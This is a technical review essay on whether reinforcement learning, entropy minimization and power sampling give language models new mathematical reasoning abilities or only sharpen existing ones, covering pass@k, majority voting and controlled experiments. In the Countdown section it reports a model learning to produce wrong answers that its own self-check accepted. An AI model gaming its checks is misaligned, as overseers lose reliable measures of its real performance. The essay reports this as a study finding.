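On an easy test, a large gain can come entirely from problems the base model could already solve with more attempts. In the curriculum study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% of MATH-500 in one attempt before the study's training, 78.2% in four and 95.4% in 256. (Other set-ups give this model a much higher single-attempt score.) Training could therefore add only about 23 problems to those the model can solve within 256 attempts. Even a 25-point gain in average accuracy on MATH-500 is very little evidence of new capabilities.

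Lucky guesses also matter more as *k* grows. An answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of success in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. With four multiple-choice options, the chance is 99% in just 16 attempts. This favours the base model, because varied guesses cover more possibilities than one confident guess repeated many times.

The test also gives full credit for a right answer with wrong reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines success by the final answer alone. If a base model reaches the right number once in 256 attempts through two errors that cancel, pass@256 counts the problem as solved. Someone would have to read the reasoning behind the correct answers to find out whether the model could solve the problem. This is practical on hard problems because the model produces few correct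 answers.

A fall in pass@k can also hide real gains. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt on one problem from one in a million to one in two, and lowers it on two others from one in 20 to zero. Average pass@256 falls from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Comparing the two models problem by problem, as Verma did, would reveal the gain.

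Raising the temperature may also recover some of the lost variety, so if two models' pass@*k* curves cross at the same temperature, the crossing might disappear when each model uses its own best temperature. However, if the base model fails to solve a problem in *k* samples, that doesn't prove it can't solve it, however large *k* is.

### The majority-vote ceiling

Majority voting is a fairer comparison for a method that trains without labels than picking the one correct answer out of 256, which requires an answer key. It also gives us a prediction to test. If majority-vote training sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, the model would end up always giving its initial majority answer, as in Theorem 1 of He and colleagues. Its accuracy on a single answer could then reach the base model's maj@k for large *k* but not exceed it.

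In an appendix to the same paper, He and colleagues report that it did exceed it. They trained two models for 100 passes on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, without the answers, and tested them on the same problems.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, maj@2 | 28.1 | 33.2 |
| Base model, maj@32 | 38.4 | 49.2 |
| Base model, maj@1024 | 37.3 | 50.8 |
| Trained model, average over 32 answers | 48.9 | 68.1 |

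More votes would not have closed the gap. The smaller model's vote was slightly less accurate with 1,024 answers than with 32. This can happen when the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, because a larger sample makes that answer more certain to win. The trained models' leads of 11.6 and 17.3 points are equal to about three and a half and five of the 30 problems.

The base scores are oddly high for AIME 2024. If ties are broken at random, maj@2 equals the accuracy of a single answer, which would be about 28% for the smaller model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports 7.5% for that model on AIME 2024. For the larger model, 33% is close to the 37.3% that Wu and colleagues measured on the easier AMC problems. The scores may therefore come from a different test than the one the paper names. If that test had more problems,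 the same percentage lead would amount to more problems solved and be harder to attribute to luck.

He and colleagues conclude that the trained model can solve "a broader range of problems than the base model". This doesn't follow from the table, because a correct answer can lose every majority vote and still appear often among the samples. We would need the base model's pass@1024 on the same problems to know. The result does count against the simplest version of the paper's theory, in which the model's answer to each problem converges to its initial majority answer.

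*Luck in the voting.* Training uses small samples, so a result other than the true favourite sometimes wins. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these sampling errors from cases where the model's true favourite is wrong. Drawing more answers reduces only the sampling errors. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often an early run of luck settles the outcome. If each answer has its own logit and two answers start well ahead of the rest, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

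$$\Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here the gap is the difference between the two logits, η is the step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. In one simulated example with eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

In this model, the second most likely answer never has better than even odds of winning, and a correct top answer can lose to a wrong second answer just as easily as the reverse. Luck alone would therefore produce a net gain of five problems only if the correct answer started as a close second unusually often, and even then the gain would require good luck. Luck is a weak explanation for gains in both language models.

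In a real network, problems and answers share weights, so training on one problem can affect the answers to others. Hwang and colleagues show that updates to less popular answers can also change the probabilities of the top two, sometimes enough to systematically favour the runner-up. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with three language models, training only a small set of added weights. Before training, they measured how the answers' logits were linked and used those measurements to predict which answers would win. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

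This link doesn't favour right answers by itself. But Hwang and colleagues cite work by Wilson and colleagues (2026) on whole batches of questions, where the updates from wrong majorities push the weights in inconsistent directions and tend to cancel out. The combined update can then resemble one from correct answers, which would improve accuracy even on problems whose own majority is wrong. This explanation fits well with the earlier experiments by He and colleagues, in which training on wrong majorities improved accuracy on other problems.

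If transfer is occurring, the majority vote should become more accurate during training. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found that maj@16 on AIME 2025 rose early in majority-vote training and then largely levelled off, so the accuracy of the base model's initial vote was not an upper limit.

Some of the gain may come from a change in answer format. A base model that often fails to state a readable answer can lose votes for reasons unrelated to mathematics. If the grading program ignores unreadable answers, voting already corrects for much of this problem. If it groups them all as "no answer", that group can win the vote, and a model that only learns to finish its answers will beat the base model's maj@k. The models in the table are from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* also noted that these models have trouble with instructions.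 Recounting the base model's votes using only the readable answers would test this explanation.

The model trained on each test question 100 times, so the table doesn't show how it would do on new ones. This training didn't include the answers, but its pretraining data may have included the questions and their solutions. If the base model gives a memorized answer in only a minority of samples, that answer loses the vote. Training could make the answer more frequent, and the model would then beat the ceiling through better recall. Testing on problems newer than the model would rule this out.

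Transfer has the most independent support of these explanations, though format and recall could easily account for part of the gain. None of them requires the model to learn anything it could not already produce. *RESTRAIN* (2025) shows that a model can often produce a right answer even when its majority answer is wrong. In a model trained with a related method, the chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as the majority shrank, while the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right dropped sharply only when the majority became very small.

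Training doesn't always take a model past what its base model can reach with better sampling. In *JURY-RL* (2026), majority-vote training on test questions slightly raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, then lowered them below where they started.

In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026), the model generates 32 solutions to each problem, and the method picks the most confident one that reaches the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model is given this solution and computes next-token probabilities at every position of all 32 solutions. The trained model learns to match those probabilities without the chosen solution in its context. On 83 AMC problems, average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary majority-vote training and 69.6% for the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues, which lowers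 entropy over meanings.

The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts. Gkountouras and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain is more than sharpening. But a model with a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 38% chance of failing all 32, so the base model could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts. The researchers also found that the model's majority vote became more accurate on tests where it had room to improve. This is better evidence against simple sharpening, because sharpening the answers to each problem separately would leave the majority answer unchanged. The method still depended on the initial consensus. It helped most where a narrow majority was right, and did harm where the model was confidently wrong.

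### Sampling from the power distribution

Sampling can also improve a single answer without a vote or an answer key. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du draw whole answers approximately from the power distribution with a power of 4. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that only needs to compare two texts at a time.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
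2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end.
3. The program compares the two versions and decides at random, with odds that depend on their probabilities, whether to keep the new one.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats on the longer text until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Let *y* be the current text, *y′* the rewritten one, *p* the base model's probability, α the power and *q* the probability of proposing one text from the other. The program accepts the new text with probability

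$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The *q* terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. When the rewriting temperature is 1/α, as it is here, the rule simplifies to

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\prod_t Z_t(y')}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}\right\}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p_t(v)^{\alpha}$$

Each $Z_t$ is close to one if the model was nearly certain at that position and smaller otherwise. The program therefore tends to keep the text where the model was more certain overall.

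In the earlier two-token example, with a power of 2, the product of the $Z_t$ is 0.052 for an answer through A and 0.43 for an answer through B. The sampler therefore always accepts a rewrite from A to B, but accepts a rewrite from B to A only 12% of the time. Low-temperature sampling chooses A 69% of the time. After repeated rewrites from the first token, the sampler instead chooses B 78% of the time, which matches the power distribution.

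Power sampling is therefore closely related to entropy minimization. The logarithm of $Z_t$ is −(α − 1) times the Rényi entropy, a variant of Shannon's measure. The low temperature makes each token choice more certain, as EM-FT does through training, and the acceptance rule favours texts with little total uncertainty, as the token version of EM-RL does. Unlike EM-FT and EM-RL, power sampling never changes the weights, so it can't add anything to the model.

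Karan and Du compared it with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and models trained with GRPO on math problems with known correct answers. Each score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one answer per problem. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
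|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| with power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| after GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| with low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| with power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| after GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, GRPO raised Qwen's score by 28.9 points and power sampling raised it by 25.2. A low temperature alone raised it by 19.4, so most of the gain didn't require power sampling. On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO by 59.8 points for Phi, but partly because of a poor training run in which GRPO lowered Phi's score from 21.3 to 13.4.

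On MATH-500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every *k* above one, and a higher pass@k than the base model until the two met at large *k*. Sharpening can therefore raise accuracy on one attempt without reducing the range of problems the model can solve over many attempts, provided that it leaves enough probability on other answers. A drop from the base model's pass@k at large *k* suggests too much sharpening or some other damage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule sharpening out.

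The comparison favours power sampling in one respect, because it generates 8.84 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. With about the same number of tokens, the base model could write nine ordinary answers and take a vote.

In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) compared a simpler method with voting, using similar compute. At each step of its reasoning, the model writes two, four or eight continuations and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. In small Qwen and Llama models, this beat greedy decoding on MATH-500 and often matched or beat a majority vote. Most of the gain came from the early steps. Performance remained high when the model chose among 16 continuations for only the first three steps.

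Selecting for confidence can also hurt performance, as it can in training. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested picking the most self-certain of several complete answers. For a Qwen3 model, this raised the score on one coding benchmark from 39.9 to 46.2 but lowered the score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 25.9 to 18.0.

### Training a model to imitate the sampler

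If power sampling and training both work by sharpening, it should be possible to train the sampler's gain into the weights. Tomihari and Sato did this earlier in 2026 by training a model on answers from a power sampler. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on its own weighted answers.

On-policy power distillation starts with two copies of the same model and trains only one. The trainable copy generates 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens, at a temperature of 0.25. The frozen copy scores each block, and the program weights each candidate by how much more probable it is under the power distribution than under the distribution that produced it. When the weights become too uneven, the program drops candidates with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. Training then makes the finished answers more probable in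 proportion to a related set of weights. Because the scores come from the frozen copy, the target stays fixed as the trained copy becomes more confident, whereas the reward in most entropy minimization changes.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way for 300 steps on grade-school questions, without the answers. The table gives its percentage scores on 200 MATH-500 problems.

| Model and temperature | One answer | Best of four |
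|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1 | 50.3 | 82.0 |
| Untrained, 0.25 | 70.1 | 85.0 |
| Trained, 1 | 73.3 | 88.5 |
| Trained, 0.25 | 78.5 | 86.0 |

Accuracy on one answer rises by about 28 points from the first row to the last, and lowering the temperature accounts for 20 of those points without any training. Four attempts per problem are too few to tell whether the model can solve new problems or is only more likely to solve ones it already could. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the rise in best-of-four scores shows the model solving more problems, but at the lower temperature the difference in those scores is only one point.

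On 250 problems, the untrained model scored 66.8% with one ordinary answer and 79.2% with a sampler that used 16 candidates. The trained model scored 78.4% with one answer, and running the sampler on it added only 1.6 points. Training therefore provided nearly all of the sampler's gain, as we would expect if the gain from training came from sharpening.

They also measured the sharpening directly. If training raised the base model's token probabilities to a power *a* and rescaled them, then at each position

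$$\log p_{\text{trained}}(v) = a \log p_{\text{base}}(v) - \log Z$$

for every token *v*. Plotting one model's log-probabilities against the other's should give a straight line with slope *a*, where a slope of 1 means no sharpening. In an experiment with a smaller Qwen model as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher, the slope was 2.02, compared with 1.14 after ordinary distillation from the same teacher at low temperature. But this was on texts the trained model wrote itself. On texts from the untrained model, the slope was only 1.21.

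The same measurement would work on a model trained by entropy minimization, and it could detect changes that comparing token ranks would miss. The choice of text would matter a great deal, because measuring only on the base model's answers might show little sharpening even if there was a lot.

Distillation helped less on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also had less to gain from sharpening. Lowering the temperature raised its MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points, and distillation raised it by 3.25. This resembles the weak results of entropy minimization on Llama. But a small gain from a lower temperature doesn't always mean a small gain from distillation. Distillation added 4.4 points for a DeepSeek mathematics model that had already gone through RL, even though a lower temperature gave it no gain.

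Training on mathematics questions also raised HumanEval scores by 3.5 to 5.3 points in four models. Gao and colleagues report larger coding gains after training on the sail problem, but training on one subject can clearly raise scores in another even when the training data contains no information about the second subject.

The MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training come from different prompts and grading programs, so differences of a few points mean little.

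| Method | Score (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 49.6 | Karan and Du |
| Untrained, low temperature | 69.0 | Karan and Du |
| Untrained, greedy, no chat template | 72.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| Untrained, power sampling | 74.8 | Karan and Du |
| Entropy minimization, three trained versions | 67.2 to 70.8 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Entropy minimization on one problem, peak score | 78.8 | Gao and colleagues |
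| Power distillation, low temperature | 78.5 | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues |

The untrained model matches the results of Agarwal and colleagues just by sampling at a low temperature, and power sampling brings it within four points of the peak that Gao and colleagues report. The base model can therefore match most, and perhaps all, of the gain on this test. Minerva would be a harder and more useful test, because leaked questions and the chat template explain little of the 24-point gain there, but none of these sampling studies reports a Minerva score for this model.

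## What training on an outside reward adds

Reinforcement learning (RL) with an outside reward is more likely than entropy minimization to improve a model beyond what better sampling can achieve, because checking against the correct answer can make a confident mistake less probable and a rare success more probable. To count as more than sharpening, entropy minimization would also have to exceed what better sampling can achieve.

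### One set-up, four objectives

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with an outside reward inside a single RL set-up. They changed only the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^{\alpha})$$

Here π is the model being trained, *r* is the reward, and $p^{\alpha}$ is the base model's power distribution. Different choices of *r* and β give four objectives.

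| Objective | Reward | Pull toward $p^{\alpha}$ | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correctness | None | Only correct answers |
| Sharpening | Log-probability under the base model | None | The base model's most probable answer |
| Tempered sampling | None | Full | The power distribution |
| Tilted sampling | Correctness | Weighted by β | The power distribution, tilted toward correct answers |

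They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps and the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000. They also ran two sharpening methods, power sampling and beam search, on the untrained models. Beam search here extends four partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on one attempt. The first two columns of figures are for MATH-500, and the other three are for Qwen3-4B on harder competition problems.

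| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, power 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Sharpening, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Task reward, best checkpoint | 66.8 | 51.5 | 43.4 | 29.0 | 16.6 |
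| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

Sharpening improved every model at first and then made it collapse, while training on the task reward stayed stable. Stopping the sharpening runs at their best checkpoint avoids the collapse, but finding that checkpoint requires knowing the correct answers.

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-3B on an outside reward didn't clearly add anything that better sampling couldn't. Beam search on the untrained model scored 69.2, two points above the model trained on the reward. On Minerva, power sampling scored 30.7 and the trained model scored 27.2. The training helped Llama more on MATH-500, where the trained model beat the best sampling method by about five points.

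Training on an outside reward gives higher scores on the harder tests, though by less than the collapsed runs suggest. The best task-reward checkpoint beats the best sharpening checkpoint by 8.0 points on AIME 2024, 3.0 on HMMT and 0.5 on AIME 2025. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 8.0 points is between two and three problems. Tilted sampling with α = 1 and a very weak pull toward the base model did better, scoring 45.3 on AIME 2024 and 35.8 on AIME 2025, so the advantage of an outside reward is probably real.

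Mittal and colleagues also conclude that sharpening without training is worse than ordinary sampling on these harder tests, but this is doubtful for power sampling. At a power of 1, the power distribution is the base model's own distribution, so the sampler should reproduce the untrained score. It scored 22.4 instead of 29.5 on AIME 2024, and 47.7 instead of 58.3 on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B. Something else about how the sampler ran must have lowered its scores by several points. Compared with its own score at a power of 1, power sampling improved accuracy on all three competition tests.

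The two kinds of training differ even less on pass@16. On AIME 2024, it rose from 45.6% to 60.0% with sharpening and to 64.4% with the task reward, both at the best checkpoint. On AIME 2025 and HMMT, the sharpened model was slightly ahead. One possible reason is that sharpening shortened the model's answers. Training limited Qwen3-4B to 4,096 tokens per answer, and if the tests used the same limit, the sharpened model would have finished some answers that the untrained model couldn't.

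### Why the most probable answer can be short and wrong

Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective itself. The training reward rose steadily while accuracy fell, so the algorithm was successfully optimizing an objective that favored bad answers.

Short answers have an advantage whenever the reward is the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model could give a wrong answer in five tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, or work the problem out correctly in 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The short answer has a total probability of 0.0024, but the long one has only 0.000035, so a perfectly sharpened model would give the short answer every time.

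To test this explanation, they removed the advantage of stopping early. In a second set of runs, the model kept generating to a fixed length even after its end marker, and the reward counted the whole text. The tests still scored only the text before the end marker. Sharpening then stayed fairly stable. Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0 on MATH-500 instead of 19.6, and Llama at 44.5 instead of 1.9.

The fixed-length runs trained on the task reward ended at 65.8 and 50.6, so the final gap between the two objectives shrank from almost 50 points to about six in both models. Those six points are a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the larger figures in the table. Even at fixed length, sharpening narrowed the range of Qwen's answers, and its pass@16 fell from 87.5% to 79.6%.

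This applies to some variants of entropy minimization more than others. The sequence version of EM-RL rewards nearly the same quantity, but direct gradient descent on token entropy, as in EM-FT, doesn't reward a model for writing less.

### Checking answers in Countdown

A model can compute other rewards for itself besides confidence. He et al. tried one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 3 × 7. Checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic, even though finding it may take many tries.

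They trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 4,000 puzzles, comparing three rewards. The first was the average log-probability per token, which the paper calls trajectory-level entropy. The second was the model's own verdict, when prompted, on whether its expression was correct. The third was a program's verdict. Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles when trained with their own verdicts than with the log-probability reward.

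The model's own verdict is an intrinsic reward because it comes from the model, although He and colleagues class it as external. Only the program's check is an outside reward. Evaluating an expression takes extra computation, which can expose an error in an answer that the model wrote with great confidence. An intrinsic reward can therefore correct some confident mistakes, provided that checking is easier for the model than solving.

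Around step 200, the self-check became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that the check accepted. The share of correct verdicts then recovered and settled above one half, and the model's true accuracy kept rising throughout. The method needs a model that can follow the checking instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them.

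### Chess moves the model rarely considered

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by building chess models from scratch, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models trained first on human games, then on puzzles with lines of play written out as reasoning, and finally with RL on puzzles that have one best move at every turn. The reward was one if every move was right and zero otherwise. The training and test puzzles had no positions in common.

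A chess position allows few legal moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of each one before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. They first tested whether RL had simply raised the move probabilities to a power, using the same kind of slope measurement as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. The slope increased during RL, so the model became sharper on average. But a straight line fitted only moderately well, and the slope varied a lot between positions.

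On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

Shen and colleagues describe the moves that RL made more likely as "nearly absent" before training, which is too strong for some of them. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. But a puzzle that requires three such moves in a row has only about a one in 16,000 chance of being solved on each attempt.

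Raising move probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the moves that rose into the top three are evidence against that form of sharpening. Sharpening whole answers is harder to rule out because it can reorder moves, as it did with tokens A and B.

For the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed during RL and sometimes fell slightly, apparently because RL strengthened some wrong moves, which offset the gains from the correct moves it newly promoted. So even when an outside reward checks every attempt, training on it can make a model more certain of its mistakes, especially on puzzles the model almost never solves, where it receives little or no positive reward.

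### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

The flat pass@16 in chess may be partly due to the supervised fine-tuning before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies with RL that rewarded correct answers, either directly or after fine-tuning on written solutions to the same questions.

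Direct RL worked surprisingly early in training. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, and pass@32 rose as well. When fine-tuning came first, RL still improved single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes largely from the earlier fine-tuning, not RL itself. But fine-tuning alone had already raised pass@32 a great deal, and after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL reached roughly the same pass@32 as fine-tuning followed by RL. It seems that either kind of training can extend the range of problems the model can solve and that whichever comes second has less left to add, so a study that measures only the second stage will find sharpening.

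Several details weaken the case for new capabilities. The researchers tested the untrained copies with eight worked examples in the prompt and the RL models with none, and the RL reward included a bonus for the right format. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning to answer in the expected way. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported figures leave these out. Thirty-two attempts is also a small number for a model that is right 2% of the time, so the test may miss problems the model could already solve.

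On the harder MATH problems, direct RL did worse than fine-tuning. The gain from RL depended heavily on pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters didn't increase the gain much, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to its pretraining did. Copies of the model with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards too.

### Combining known skills

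Even if RL can only build on pretraining, it might combine old skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 invented functions on strings of text. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function by itself. The functions had meaningless names, so the model had to remember what each one did. The team then trained it with RL, showing it only the names and rewarding correct output. One version trained on single functions and another on nested pairs. The tests used nested functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

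RL on single string functions raised a model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy on three or more nested functions stayed near zero. RL on nested pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs produced almost no such gain. After RL on string functions, a model that already had the basic skills for Countdown also reached 35% on harder Countdown puzzles, although it had not practised combining those skills.

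An accuracy of 5% means the base model could already solve some triple problems, but Yuan and colleagues also found large gains in pass@k on problems where the base model's pass@k was near zero. They argue that average scores on mixed tests hide such gains, because the base model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. Llama has surely seen nested function calls in ordinary code, though, so RL may have taught it to apply a familiar pattern to unfamiliar functions.

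Models seem to need practice at combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after RL but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same gap, and also that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new shapes of expression but remained weak on some deeply nested ones.

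Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed the doubt about pretraining by creating all the data themselves. Their small Transformer learned a system of rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In pretraining, it saw only single steps. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right final letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working one step at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

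On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL on only the three easier levels, it could solve some problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts. The rules were known, so the researchers could check every step. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers produced many invalid shortcuts, because an answer can be correct by luck despite a bad step, and fine-tuning copies that step too. RL also learned from failed attempts, in which bad steps were more common.

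A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single simplification steps, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had neither shown nor required.

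This is the best evidence that an outside reward can add a new capability, as long as the limit on answer length counts as part of the budget. With more tokens per answer, the pretrained model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time, though it would still have lacked the shortcuts.

### The case that RL only unlocks what pretraining stored

Some researchers think RL only unlocks abilities a model already has, which is also how Gao and colleagues see entropy minimization. Yue and colleagues support this view of RL with pass@k curves, and Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) support it with a controlled experiment in *Select and Improve*.

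They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a number system with 11 scrambled symbols. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forward through the operations suits the first type, and undoing them from the end suits the second. Before RL, they taught some models only the forward method, some only the backward method, and some both, chosen at random.

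During RL on longer problems, the forward models levelled off at about 60% and the backward models at about 50%. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method to use when. None of the models that had seen only one method invented the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects among existing strategies and improves them, but doesn't create new ones.

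Their RL runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the rewriting experiment, shortcuts became common only after thousands of iterations. The two step counts aren't directly comparable, but runs this short are weak evidence that something can never happen.

Other results also suggest that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. In the chess study, a model's loss after pretraining closely predicted its score after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained general-purpose Qwen and Llama models on chess and found that their puzzle scores stopped improving early. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model didn't help, and the paper suggests that the models knew too little about chess to begin with.

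Much of this disagreement is about what counts as new. If a new strategy can't build on old ones, a shortcut made from known steps doesn't qualify, and probably no training method could produce a strategy that does. If "new" means solving problems the model previously couldn't solve within a stated budget, the rewriting and circuit experiments show that RL can teach a model something new. They also show that this depends on pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained on data with few consecutive reduction steps, the shortcuts never became common.

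### Withholding facts and skills

A matching experiment for entropy minimization would begin with a small model and a corpus whose contents are known. The corpus might describe thousands of invented people, each with a random three-digit code, but leave out some of the codes. It might also include examples of a set of functions used one at a time, never nested. A model trained on this corpus could infer how the nested functions behave, but it could not infer the missing codes.

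The researchers would then train copies of the model on the same questions. One copy would minimize token entropy, and another would receive an outside reward. Other copies would get random rewards or training that raises entropy, to show how much improvement comes from almost any training. The pretraining text should already use the test's answer format, so that better formatting can't raise the score. The researchers should also fix the number of steps in advance, so that they don't use correct answers to choose a checkpoint.

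The table gives the results we would expect.

| What pretraining contained | After entropy minimization | After training on an outside reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right code, stated often | More reliable recall | More reliable recall |
| A wrong code, stated more often than the right one | More errors | Correction, for people in the training questions |
| No code | One in 1,000, by chance | Some codes learned, for people in the training questions |
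| Single functions, never nested | Unknown | Improvement, if training includes nested functions |

The missing codes are a useful control because an outside reward can teach them. With eight guesses per question and 125 passes through the questions, a model that guesses evenly among the possible codes has a 63% chance of guessing a given code at least once, and the reward then marks that guess as correct. If the outside reward taught the model some missing codes and entropy minimization taught it none, that would show the test can detect new knowledge.

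To test for a new capability with the nested functions, the researchers would first sample thousands of answers per problem from the base model, with a generous length limit, and also try power sampling. They would then train the model by entropy minimization. If it reliably solved problems that the base model had never solved, with valid steps, sharpening would be a poor explanation.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with an entropy reward. Gao and colleagues pretrained a model on filtered data, but their filter removed test material rather than particular facts or skills. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) could serve as a template because it uses synthetic tasks and fully controls the data at each stage, but its RL uses an outside reward.

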